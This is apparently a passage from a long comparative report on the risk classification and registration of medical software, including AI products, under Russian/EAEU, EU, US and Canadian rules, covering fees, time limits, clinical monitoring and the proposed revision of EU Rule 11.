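Finally, the developer applies to Roszdravnadzor through the state services website. One of two institutes under Roszdravnadzor reviews the evidence, and Roszdravnadzor decides. These are the time limits for the whole process:

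| Stage | Who does it | Longest time in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Technical trials | Accredited laboratory | 30 |
| Preliminary analysis for the clinical trial | Hospital | 10 |
| Clinical trial | Hospital | No fixed limit; several months in practice |
| Check of the application | Roszdravnadzor | 5 |
| Decision to start registration | Roszdravnadzor | 3 |
| Instructions to the experts | Roszdravnadzor | 3 |
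| Expert review | One of the two institutes | 10 |
| Final decision | Roszdravnadzor | 10 |

The last five stages add up to 31 working days, the limit in Decree 1684 for software of every class. This limit excludes the time the developer takes to correct the application (up to 30 working days) and answer the experts' questions (up to 50). A developer who needs all of that time could wait 111 working days, more than five months. The experts cannot contact the developer directly, and Roszdravnadzor sends their questions only once, so submitting incomplete documents is risky.

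The experts must reject a program if the evidence does not show that it is safe and effective, or if they find that its risk of harm exceeds its effectiveness. The developer then has 10 working days to object, and Roszdravnadzor has 30 to consider the objection. A program's registration does not expire.

### What changes from class to class

Fees rise with the class. According to BRACE Law Firm, which gave the same amounts on 4 February and 24 March 2026, a developer pays 11,000 roubles for registration itself, plus a fee for the expert review. The developer pays separately for trials. Testing organisations calculate their prices using a Health Ministry method, and the ministry also sets maximum amounts.

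| | Class 1 | Class 2a | Class 2b | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review fee (roubles) | 72,000 | 104,000 | 136,000 | 184,000 |
| Review and registration fees together | 83,000 | 115,000 | 147,000 | 195,000 |
| Limit for the expert review | 10 working days | 10 working days | 10 working days | 10 working days |
| Production inspection | Optional | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Clinical monitoring after registration | None | None | None | Three years |

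The review fee for class 3 is about two and a half times the fee for class 1, but the experts get no extra time. Higher classes face stricter checks mainly through the production inspection and clinical monitoring.

**Class 2b** also requires an inspection. If the developer of the arrhythmia program also makes the class 2b program that estimates the risk of colorectal cancer, inspectors must examine the company before it can apply to register the second program. They look at production, control, document handling and other processes, and judge the company's quality management system against GOST ISO 13485-2017, the Russian version of the international standard for device makers. The same two institutes that review applications carry out the inspections, which can take up to 90 working days, or more than four months. Staff who inspected the company may not review its product.

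A software company has no assembly line, so the inspection probably concentrates on how it designs, tests and corrects its code. Rules written for factories still apply. Under Decree 1684, residential premises cannot serve as a production site, so a start-up that works from a flat needs non-residential premises.

Products in classes 2b and 3 must be inspected again before the inspection report expires. Otherwise, Roszdravnadzor suspends the registration and can eventually cancel it.

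A developer in class 1 or 2a can also choose to have an inspection. If the inspection covers design and development, the developer can later change the registration file without another expert review, as long as the program keeps its purpose and principle of operation. Roszdravnadzor then has 18 working days to process the change. In class 2b, only minor changes such as a new company name or trademark qualify for this shorter process. Other changes need an expert review, and the limit is 36 working days. Because manufacturers revise software often, this difference may matter more over the years than the 32,000 roubles between the two review fees.

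**Class 3** adds clinical monitoring. For three years after registration, the developer must collect information on how safe and effective the program is in use and send Roszdravnadzor a report by 1 February each year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer has to design the study before registration, because the application must include a plan with the aims, the statistical methods, the choice of patients and their minimum number. If Roszdravnadzor does not receive the report, it suspends the registration for 30 working days and can then cancel it.

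Developers of software in every class must monitor its safety by collecting reports of harmful events and acting on them. They have 20 working days to tell Roszdravnadzor about a threat to life or health, according to the 2021 article by Gusev, Morozov and colleagues.

Under the AI rule, an arrhythmia program with a neural network is in class 3, so its fees are 80,000 roubles higher than those of a conventional version. Its developer also needs a production inspection and must submit three yearly reports. The extra fee is small compared with even one programmer's salary, so if class 3 discourages small companies, the inspection and monitoring are the more likely reasons. No source gives a typical price for either.

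### Two special procedures for AI

Decree 1684 took effect in March 2025. That month, Astapenko (2025), by then head of the Health Ministry department for medicines and medical devices, presented two of its features that matter to AI developers: an alternative registration route for Russian-made devices and special rules for changing the files of AI software.

The alternative route has a branch for AI that processes X-ray images, including CT scans, mammograms and photofluorograms. Developers can use this branch if the clinical trials take place at the Moscow centre for diagnostics and telemedicine, where Zinchenko and colleagues work. Developers of AI for ultrasound or MRI, which do not use X-rays, cannot use it, but they can still take the general route for Russian-made devices if one of Roszdravnadzor's two institutes runs the technical trials and a national medical research centre runs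 the clinical trials.

The route that BRACE Law Firm calls "accelerated" can take up to 42 working days, compared with 31 for ordinary software registration. BRACE lists 25 days for the expert review and 10 for registration, but the decree also allows five for Roszdravnadzor to assess the experts' conclusion and two for the institute to notify the developer. The name makes more sense for hardware, because ordinary registration of a device that needs trials on human subjects has a limit of 50 working days, not counting the trials.

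The route may still save time in practice. The experts question the developer directly, and they start work as soon as the documents arrive, before Roszdravnadzor has opened a case. If they find the evidence inadequate, they return their conclusion to the developer, and Roszdravnadzor doesn't have to issue a refusal. Whether this makes up for the 11 extra working days depends on how close each institution comes to its time limits.

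The second procedure is for new versions of AI software, and only for programs that automatically send Roszdravnadzor information about the data they process, the results they produce and any harmful events. The new version must have the same purpose and principle of operation as the old one. The developer files a short application with the new version number and a reference to the clinical trial results, and there is no expert review. BRACE Law Firm gives a limit of five working days, but the decree allows five for checking the application and another five for the decision.

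Even ten working days is much shorter than the 36 for a change that needs an expert review. Oddly, a class 3 neural network that estimates cancer risk can therefore get a new version registered in two weeks, while a conventional class 2b program for the same purpose may need more than seven weeks. The complaint that class 3 slows down updates is thus weaker for AI programs that report to Roszdravnadzor automatically.

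Under this procedure, the regulator has to spot a bad update from the data it receives, because experts don't check the update beforehand. If Roszdravnadzor finds that a developer has used the procedure for a change that goes beyond the version number, it cancels the registration. It may be difficult to decide which changes do so. For example, a developer who retrains a network on twice as many scans keeps the program's purpose and arguably its operating principle, but the program may give different answers for many patients.

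The procedure partly meets the 2021 request by Gusev, Morozov and colleagues for a simple notification. But the application must still identify the clinical trial results, and the decree does not make clear whether results for the old version are enough.

### What monitoring found in Moscow

The Moscow centre's tests were a trial of a monitoring method that Zinchenko and colleagues designed for class 3 AI products. In autumn 2021, an average of 13% of studies had technical flaws, above the limit of 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points.

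That average may overstate how often flaws occurred in everyday use. The team chose the samples so that the AI had found signs of disease in 75% of the studies, because a finding triggers extra functions, such as marking the diseased area. Extra functions create more chances for something to go wrong, and far fewer images would show disease in ordinary screening.

The size of the later improvement is unclear. In the abstract, Zinchenko and colleagues write that flaws decreased "to 5%", which would put the products well within the limit, but in the main text they describe "a 5% reduction". That could mean a fall of five percentage points, from 13% to 8%, which is also within the limit, or a fall of 5% of the original figure, which would leave flaws in more than 12% of studies.

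The team also carried out a clinical validation, which measures how often the program gives the right answer. They started with 1,536 X-ray and photofluorography images from 18 models of equipment, then removed images of poor technical quality and controversial ones that doctors could not reliably call normal or diseased. They report that the program's accuracy on the remaining images supported its developer's claims. However, a program is most likely to fail on the kinds of images they removed, which are also the ones a doctor would most want help with, so it would probably be less accurate in a busy clinic.

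For the risk class, the study is most useful as evidence about how often to check a program. Its technical tests took place weekly or monthly, while class 3 developers must report yearly. If a program started marking areas outside the lungs in March, a monthly test would probably reveal it by April, but a developer who did only what the law requires might not report it until the following February. The three-year limit is also hard to explain by risk, because hospitals may replace their scanners in the fourth year and the program may then perform worse. Zinchenko and colleagues note that the US FDA recommends monitoring for a product's whole life.

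The study cannot show that AI software belongs in class 3, because it included no conventional software. An arrhythmia program in class 2a might have as many flaws, but its developer is not required to carry out the clinical monitoring that might find them.

### How many AI products have been through it

Russia had registered three AI products by early 2021, according to Gusev, Morozov and colleagues: Webiomed, which predicts health risks, and two platforms for medical images, Botkin.AI and Care Mentor AI. It registered all three between April and December 2020. Deputy health minister Vadim Vankov told a parliamentary hearing that most of the 60 products registered by October 2026 analyse radiology images, RIA Novosti reported. He also said that every Russian region should be using at least five such devices by the end of the year.

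The increase is about ten products a year. Class 3 has clearly not closed the market to AI, but the count is weak evidence of how much the class has held AI back, because nobody records the products that companies decided not to make. The large share of radiology products has several possible explanations. Vankov said that medical AI was first used in radiology. Moscow's experiment gave developers somewhere to test radiology products, and hospitals hold many images that suit trials on existing data.

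### The end of the national route, and what changed in 2026

National registration closes on 31 December 2027. For a class 3 product, the technical trials, the hospital's preliminary analysis and the production inspection can take up to 130 working days (more than six months) if they happen one after another, and the clinical trial may add several more months. A developer who starts in December 2026 should be able to apply in time, but one who starts in the summer of 2027 may not.

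In March 2026, the Russian Ministry of Health listed new rules it was drafting for technical and clinical trials, safety monitoring and the reporting of harmful events, all planned for September 2026. If the ministry kept to its timetable, these rules have replaced the 2020 and 2021 orders on which some of the time limits above are based, including the 30 working days for technical trials. New rules for the expert review are planned for 1 March 2027. According to *Changes in Medical Device Regulation in the Russian Federation* (Astapenko, 2025), a separate law made the entry in the state register the official proof of registration from 1 March 2026.

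The EAEU procedure also changed when an amendment of July 2025 took effect on 24 February 2026. mts.kg's *Changes to the Rules for Registration and Examination* reports that the amendment made clinical trials compulsory even for classes 1 and 2a. Astapenko described it more cautiously, as an adjustment to the list of documents for those classes. If mts.kg is right, a low class no longer lets the developer of the conventional arrhythmia program avoid a clinical trial by choosing the EAEU procedure.

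Class 3 software will still need three years of clinical monitoring after the national route ends, because EAEU law also requires it. The two special procedures for AI are part of the Russian decree, so unless the EAEU adopts something similar, developers of new AI products will lose both after 2027. Developers of already registered products will lose the quick filing of new versions a year later.

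## 2017 to 2026: the European Union's software rule and its proposed revision

The European Union (EU) wrote N12's ideas into law in 2017, three years before Russia did. Its rule puts nearly all medical software in class 2a or higher and does not mention artificial intelligence.

The EU's software rule is Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which entered into force in May 2017 and has applied to new devices since 26 May 2021. The EU's four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, run from lowest to highest risk, like Russia's 1, 2a, 2b and 3. The border between I and IIa matters most to a developer. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, explains that manufacturers can declare for themselves that their lowest-risk devices meet the requirements. For higher classes, a notified body, which is a private company that a national authority designates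 for this work, has to check.

In the EU, moving a program from class I to class IIa means that someone outside the company must examine it before it goes on sale. The same step matters much less in Russia, where even a class 1 program goes through expert review.

### The clauses of Rule 11

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
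| The same, if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if such a decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitoring vital parameters, if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Everything else | I |

The first row covers far more software than it seems to. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) treats all medical software as supplying information for decisions, so it applies the clause in that row even to programs that only estimate someone's risk of developing a disease.

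The phrase "may cause" is a problem because almost any medical decision may cause a death if enough goes wrong afterwards. A May 2025 draft of the revised guidance limits the phrase to harm that is "reasonably likely" when the software's information is incorrect. Without such a limit, class III would include a large share of medical software.

The monitoring clause covers software that only monitors. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, it keeps such software in the same class as a hardware monitor that does the same job. Heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and body temperature are all vital parameters. Software that monitors them continuously in intensive care is in class IIb, but software that reads them at a routine check-up or at home is in class IIa.

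Little software remains in class I. One of the group's few examples is an app that uses a woman's temperature and menstrual cycle to work out her fertile days and help her conceive. An app that does the same calculation for contraception is in class IIb, under a separate rule, where a wrong answer may cause an unwanted pregnancy rather than delay a wanted one.

Other MDR rules can apply to software, and the strictest applicable rule decides the class. Rule 22, for example, covers devices that diagnose a patient and adjust the treatment accordingly. A program for depression that changes the therapy based on its own diagnostic results is in class III, but it is in class IIa if a specialist looks at the results and chooses the therapy. The grid has no such provision, so a program's autonomy affects its class in the EAEU only if it changes the category or the type of information.

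### One axis in the law, two in the guidance

On a plain reading, the first clause of Rule 11 classifies software only by how much harm a decision could cause. The guidance adds N12's second axis, which is how strongly the software influences that decision.

The Medical Device Coordination Group consists of representatives of all EU member states. Its guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the MDR with legal force. The group revised the guidance in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). A table in the revision assigns an EU class to each cell of N12.

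The text of Rule 11 and the table can lead to very different classes. For example, the group puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, an inherited fault that raises the risk of some cancers, in class IIa, because cancer is a critical disease but the software only informs the doctor. But a badly chosen chemotherapy may well cause death, and under the text of the rule that puts the software in class III.

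A company with such a product can point out that the EU designed Rule 11 to mirror the IMDRF framework, and that every member state is represented in the group that wrote the table. A notified body that prefers class III can reply that the legislators left the second axis out of the rule and that guidance cannot add it. The company's argument is probably stronger in practice, because the national authorities that supervise notified bodies helped write the guidance. But a developer who relies on that argument cannot be certain it will hold until the Court decides a case or the legislators change the text.

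### The EU table beside the grid

Here is the guidance table, with the EAEU class for the cell in the same position in brackets:

| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III (3) | IIb (2b) | IIa (2a) |
| Serious | IIb (2b) | IIa (2a) | IIa (1) |
| Non-serious | IIa (2a) | IIa (1) | IIa (1) |

Six cells match, and the EU class is one step higher in the other three. The formula for N12 still works with one change. If 4, 3, 2 and 1 stand for classes III, IIb, IIa and I, then:

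class = max(2, 4 − *s* − *i*)

The lowest level is 2, whereas N12 and the grid start at 1. This raises every cell that would otherwise be in the lowest class, so six of the nine cells are in IIa. A program that lists treatments for a mild rash gets the same class as one that lists treatments for cancer.

The floor makes the EU scheme less precise for the lowest-risk software, but because of it, someone outside the company looks at almost every medical program. Neither axis covers how often the software is wrong, and this outside check partly makes up for that.

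Even where the cells of the EU and EAEU grids match, a program can get a different class in each, because the EU kept N12's information axis and the EAEU replaced it with sufficiency and urgency. For example, the EU guidance puts the chemotherapy program in class IIa, but the EAEU grid would probably put it in 2b, because a ranked list of options for a cancer patient is incomplete information (the second type) about a grave disease (category A).

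For skin cancer, by contrast, the guidance places software that both analyses images for melanoma and controls the scanner that takes them in class 3. The mole program whose answer a biopsy must confirm probably falls in the lower class 2b in the grid, because its information is incomplete.

The EU table also has fewer gaps, because the lowest level of each axis covers "everything else", so every program has a cell. The app for mild hay fever that people use without a medical worker does not fit the EAEU's categories, but the EU table puts it in the bottom row, as class IIa.

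### Three products, with and without AI

Both risk factors in Rule 11 depend on the manufacturer's intended use and not on the technology, as Niemiec notes. A program therefore keeps its EU class when a neural network replaces written rules, as long as its purpose stays the same. The table shows how this applies to three of the official EAEU examples. The EU classes are inferred from the closest examples in the guidance.

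| Product | EAEU without AI | EAEU with AI | EU, with or without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two kinds of stroke apart | 3 | 3 | III |
| Helping doctors diagnose arrhythmias | 2a | 3 | IIb, perhaps IIa |
| Remote monitoring of elderly patients with several chronic diseases | 1 | 3 | IIa, perhaps IIb |

The stroke program is the easy one. The guidance puts software that diagnoses from images, for treatment decisions in acute stroke, in class III.

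The closest match for the arrhythmia program is a phone app that analyses the user's heartbeat and reports abnormalities to a physician. The app is in class IIb if this information is meant to guide the diagnosis, because the group considers the situation critical. The IMDRF had classified the situation for its own arrhythmia program as serious, which would lead to class IIa. The guidance doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the app's users are at home and may have nobody nearby if their heart rhythm becomes dangerous.

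Monitoring vital signs at home puts software in class IIa, so the monitoring program would be at least one class higher in the EU than in the EAEU. Because the program also recognises signs of arrhythmia and alerts someone, an examiner could compare it with the heartbeat app and ask for class IIb.

For these three products, the EU is at least as strict as the EAEU when the software contains no AI, and the EAEU is at least as strict when it does.

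### How the AI Act adds duties without changing the class

The EU also regulates AI in medical devices through the AI Act of 2024, which applies across many industries. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI covering data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A medical AI program is high-risk if it is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and a notified body must take part in its assessment. In *Regulatorische Einordnung KI-basierter Produkte für die medizinische Anwendung* ("Regulatory classification of AI-based products for medical use"), Luckner and Lauer (2025) expect most medical AI to be high-risk because devices in class IIa and above require a notified body. Luckner works at the German health ministry and Lauer at the federal institute that oversees medical devices.

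In the EU, the developer classifies the device first, and the class largely determines whether the extra AI duties apply. In Russia the order is reversed, and the use of AI determines the class.

Luckner and Lauer warn that the AI Act's "high-risk" label is easy to misread, because a high-risk AI system need not be a high-risk medical device. Even a few class I devices qualify, because notified bodies check those that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. The two officials question how "risk-based" the Act is in such cases. AI that a hospital develops for its own use falls outside the high-risk category, however dangerous an error might be, because no notified body is involved.

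Defining AI is also a problem in the EU, though the EU may draw the boundary differently. Luckner and Lauer cite European Commission guidance that counts many early medical expert systems as AI, including systems built on logic and expert knowledge. The program that applies twenty rules written by doctors to suspected meningitis probably isn't AI under the EAEU definition, but it might be under the Commission's guidance. Wrongly deciding whether a program is AI has a smaller effect in the EU, where the mistake adds or removes duties but doesn't change the device class.

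This arrangement resembles the two-level model that Levchenko proposed for Russia in September 2026, with a base class set by clinical risk and added requirements for AI. It also suggests who would check the second level, since the notified body can examine the AI requirements together with the rest of the device. However, two laws then apply to one product. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that a combined assessment does not remove the need to meet both sets of requirements.

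In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2028. The law also lets the European Commission limit some AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed acts by 2 August 2027, so a developer who starts work in December 2026 knows the device class but not yet the full list of AI duties.

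In December 2025, the Commission had proposed a simpler solution, which was to move the device laws to another section of the AI Act's first annex so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Parliament and the Council of member state governments chose the other solution in the Omnibus, but Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues note that the laws could still be moved in a later revision.

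### Sixty-nine apps and four votes

Even a well-designed rule can give different results when different people apply it. In *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024) tested this on popular phone apps that use game elements such as points and badges.

On 27 July 2023 the team collected the top 50 free and top 50 paid apps in the medical and fitness categories of the Apple and Google stores, for Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. After removing duplicates and a few apps they could not open, they had 863. Of these, 328 were health apps, 77 of which used game elements. The team dropped eight that served only as interfaces for sensors or other hardware, which left 69. Regulatory experts cast four votes on each app for its most likely status, from "not a medical device" up to class III.

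The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The experts reached 0.40 on whether an app was a medical device and 0.33 on its class. If two random votes would match 40% of the time, a value of 0.33 means that the experts' votes would match about 60% of the time.

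The panel judged 32 apps not to be devices and 37 to be devices or possible devices. The votes on the class were unanimous for only 18 of the 37: ten in class I, seven in IIa and one in IIb. The other 19 split as follows:

| Range of the votes | Apps |
|---|---|
| Not a device, or IIa | 8 |
| From not a device to IIa | 4 |
| From not a device to IIb | 4 |
| From IIa to III | 3 |

Freyer, Wrona and colleagues suspect a mix of three causes: differing expert opinions, ambiguous rules, and new kinds of apps that legislators did not foresee. They also report that some national authorities have refused to register any app in class I, while others accept such registrations. The panel's ten unanimous votes for class I show that these experts, at least, thought some apps belonged there.

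The low kappa is weaker evidence against Rule 11 itself than it first appears. The experts could answer "not a device", and at least one did so for 16 of the 19 apps they disagreed on. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the definition of a medical device, which has to be settled before any classification rule applies. Fitness and lifestyle apps are also unusually close to that boundary, so four experts would probably agree more often about software for radiotherapy planning.

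For eight apps, the choice was between "not a device" and IIa. The floor leaves no milder result between the two, so when experts disagreed, one would let the company sell the app without any device procedure and another would send it to a notified body. The panel considered 21 of the 69 apps to be on the market without the required approval, and another 10 to be possibly so.

One example in the official guidance contradicts the guidance's own table. The Estonian version of the 2025 revision, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Juhised tarkvara kvalifitseerimiseks ja liigitamiseks* (2019), puts software that scores depression in class IIb. But it describes the case as a serious situation in which the software drives clinical management, which the table assigns to IIa. The English draft had described the same software as making a diagnosis, which does lead to IIb. The error may have come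 from the translation, but it shows how a single word can move a product by one class.

The grid would probably produce similar disagreements, because terms like "complex therapy" and "high risk" are no clearer than the terms in Rule 11. The AI rule would settle some of them. One app in the study offered an "AI doctor" based on GPT-4, a large language model, and gave incorrect medical advice when the team tested it. Experts' votes on its class ranged from IIa to III. Under the EAEU rules, experts who agreed that it was a medical device would have had to put it in class 3.

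That is an advantage of the AI rule, and a high class seems reasonable for this app. But experts would agree just as readily under the rule about a harmless AI program, so agreement alone does not show that the class is right. They would still have to agree on whether the app was a device and, for other products, on whether the software counted as AI.

### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the device laws. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission argues that the present rules often impose costs out of proportion to the risk. It estimates that the simplifications as a whole would save more than €3 billion a year. According to the proposal's summary of the changes, certain devices, including some software, would move to lower classes.

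Medical software would be in class I by default. A program would move to a higher class if its output informs or drives clinical management, and that class would depend on how serious the situation is. The revised rule would thus contain both of N12's axes, which would largely end the dispute over whether guidance can add the second one.

The first reactions to the proposed Rule 11 differed. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) described the change as widening the lower classes, with the main benefit that some products would no longer need a notified body. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the new rule largely confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or higher.

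In November 2026, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues examined the wording of the proposed rule and concluded that class I would probably remain an exception, although the rule calls it the default. On their reading, software that only informs clinical management would already be in class IIa if the situation is serious or critical, and software for non-serious situations can also fall into IIa. Where more than one part of the rule fits, the strictest still applies.

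If they are right, the monitoring program for elderly patients would stay in class IIa, because the IMDRF placed its version among software that informs in a serious situation. The bottom-right cell, for software that only informs in a non-serious situation, seems to be the only one that could move to class I. The EU would then still be stricter than the grid in two of the three cells where they now differ.

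They also object to where the new border would lie. The distinction between informing and driving clinical management is vague in N12. Under the present guidance it never decides between class I and IIa, but under the proposal it could. A company that wrongly described its program as informing might then sell it with no outside check. Today the same mistake would put the program at most one class too low, and a notified body would still be involved.

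The AI Act would make this mistake more serious. One word in the intended purpose could move an AI program from class IIa to class I, where it would normally lose both its notified-body review and its high-risk status under the Act.

One of the five authors works for Philips, a large manufacturer of medical devices, and another for a law firm. Manufacturers have an interest in lower classes, but anyone can check the argument about the wording against the proposed text. The warning about misclassification goes against that interest, because it supports more caution with class I.

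The Commission's best answer is that companies could save money even if their software stayed in the same class. For class IIa and most class IIb software, a notified body would assess the technical documentation of one representative product per group or category. The five-year limit on certificates would end, and small companies would pay lower fees. When a manufacturer and a notified body disagree about a class, national authorities could ask a panel of experts for an opinion. The panel would address the kind of disagreement that the 69 apps revealed, but only after a dispute had arisen.

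The proposal would also help developers who update AI models. A significant change can now require a new assessment, so many manufacturers freeze their models once they are on the market. Under the proposal, a manufacturer and a notified body could agree in advance on a plan of permitted changes. Unlike Russia's quick filing of new AI versions, this would let the notified body judge the changes beforehand. But as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues note, the plan would cover only changes that the developer can foresee.

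The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council have equal say over it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the file as still in progress in March. By late August, Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments, and Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues thought the proposal could still be adopted, be heavily revised or fail. Until both institutions agree on a text, developers have to classify their software under the 2017 version of Rule 11.

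## How the United States, Canada and China classify the same software

The United States, Canada and China also grade medical devices by risk, but none of them has made the N12 table law. In the United States, software takes the class of the device type it belongs to. Canada uses N12's two axes to interpret rules that it wrote for hardware. China considers what the software does and, for software that uses AI, how well established the algorithm is.

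### United States: the class belongs to the device type

US law assigns each type of device to one of three classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). A regulation describes each type, and every product of that type has the same class. People often mistakenly claim that the FDA classifies software by the N12 table, which is understandable because an FDA official led the group that wrote N12 and the agency reprinted the table on its website.

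The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) explains that any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 is automatically in class III, the highest class, however low its risk, and needs premarket approval unless the FDA decides otherwise. A company can usually avoid this in one of two ways. If a similar device is already legally on the market, the company can file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that its product is "substantially equivalent". If there is none, it can ask the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II, which is called De Novo classification.

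In September 2017 Viz.ai submitted ContaCT, stroke triage software that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist. In February 2018 the FDA put it in class II by the De Novo route and created a new device type for it. Software of this type alerts clinicians to urgent images. It does not mark a spot on the image or remove other cases from the queue, and doctors still read every scan as they would without it.

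The FDA puts a device in Class II when the general rules for all devices are not sufficient, but it knows enough about the device to write specific requirements, called special controls. For triage software, the manufacturer must describe its algorithms and test them on enough cases from important patient groups and types of scanner. The labelling must report the software's accuracy with its statistical uncertainty and warn of situations in which the software may fail. These controls address the chance of a wrong output, which neither axis of the grid covers.

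The FDA also warned that a correct alert could do harm by delaying the reading of another patient's scan or by leading doctors to treat the alert as a diagnosis. N12 warned about a similar shift from aid to diagnosis. The FDA relies on testing and labelling to prevent this, so the problem could still occur in a hospital that ignores the label.

Once the type existed, other companies could compare their products with ContaCT. In April 2020, the FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, which looks for bleeding inside the skull, as a class II device under the same regulation. According to the FDA's database, the type covers urgent images of any part of the body and includes software with or without AI. A program for a life-threatening stroke and one for a less serious but urgent finding can therefore share a class, although N12 would put them in different categories.

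This is strong evidence that the FDA does not use the table, and its recent guidance supports this conclusion. The agency's 2026 guidance on decision support mentions N12 only as a source of additional information. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew another document with IMDRF origins, its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. While that guidance was in force, the FDA wrote that the document did not change what companies had to submit.

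Under the US method, a company that copies an existing kind of product can easily predict its class, but the first company to make a new kind does not know the class until the FDA decides. A developer in the EAEU can look for the right cell in the table of clinical situations and information types before writing any code.

The type for triage software is also narrow. The software in the official EAEU example tells two kinds of stroke apart, which goes beyond an alert to a diagnostic answer, so its developer would have to find another suitable type or ask the FDA to create one.

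### Decision support outside US device law

Some software that would have a class in other countries has none in the United States. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed certain decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system such as a heart monitor.
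2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued 23 days earlier, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate health committee, considered it stricter than the statute. Like the earlier versions, the new guidance is not binding, so a company may argue for a different reading of the law.

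Under the first criterion, the kind of data matters more than the illness. The arrhythmia program analyses heart traces, so it remains a device whether it uses cardiologists' written rules or a neural network. A program that works from a doctor's written report of the same heart trace may not be a device. The FDA likewise treats a single blood sugar result as medical information but readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

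The FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease and strokes from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. This holds even if the program gives the doctor only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. But if the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The program that lists treatments for septic shock would probably also be a device, because in such an emergency the doctor has no time to review the reasons behind the list.

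The fourth criterion makes openness a factor in whether software is legally a device, whereas N12 recommends openness but does not use it to set the category. The FDA advises developers to describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language. AI is among the methods it lists, so using AI does not by itself make a program a device. A neural network that estimates a long-term risk from ordinary test results might therefore fall outside US device law, while the EAEU would put it in class 3.

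There is a good case for exempting such software from device law if doctors can check its answers. But a doctor cannot learn from a description of the training data why a network gave a particular answer for a particular patient. And if a company wrongly concludes that its program meets the criteria, the FDA might not review the program before hospitals start using it. As a partial remedy, the government can bring a function back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

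The exemption applies only to software for health professionals. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

### Canada: N12 as a guide to older rules

Canada has four classes, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest). Health Canada's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Definition and Classification* (2019) treats software as an "active" device because it runs on a source of energy. The EAEU also treated software as active until 2023, but Canada gives a program its own class even when it works with another device.

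Three rules for active devices apply to most medical software. (Software that counts as a laboratory test follows separate rules.)

- **Rule 10(2)** puts software for monitoring, assessing or diagnosing a condition in class III if a wrong reading could result in immediate danger.
- **Rule 10(1)** puts other software for imaging or monitoring the body's processes in class II.
- **Rule 12** puts everything else in class I.

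Health Canada then uses N12's axes to suggest which rule fits:

| What the software does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | II or III | I or II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II or III | I or II |
| Informs clinical management | I or II | I or II | I or II |

No cell in Health Canada's table leads to class IV, and seven of the nine cells allow two classes, so the developer has to return to the wording of the rules to choose between them. Health Canada describes the table as general direction only and makes the final decision itself.

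Some official examples are hard to reconcile with the table. Health Canada's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Classification Examples* (2022) puts software that measures breast density, to help evaluate a woman's risk of breast cancer, in class II. Breast cancer can kill, and helping to predict the risk of a disease counts as driving clinical management, so the table seems to require class III. Health Canada may consider screening a serious situation rather than a critical one, or it may consider that a wrong density figure creates no immediate danger, which Rule 10(2) requires for class III. On the second reading, the EAEU's program for colorectal cancer risk, class 2b there, would probably be in class II in Canada.

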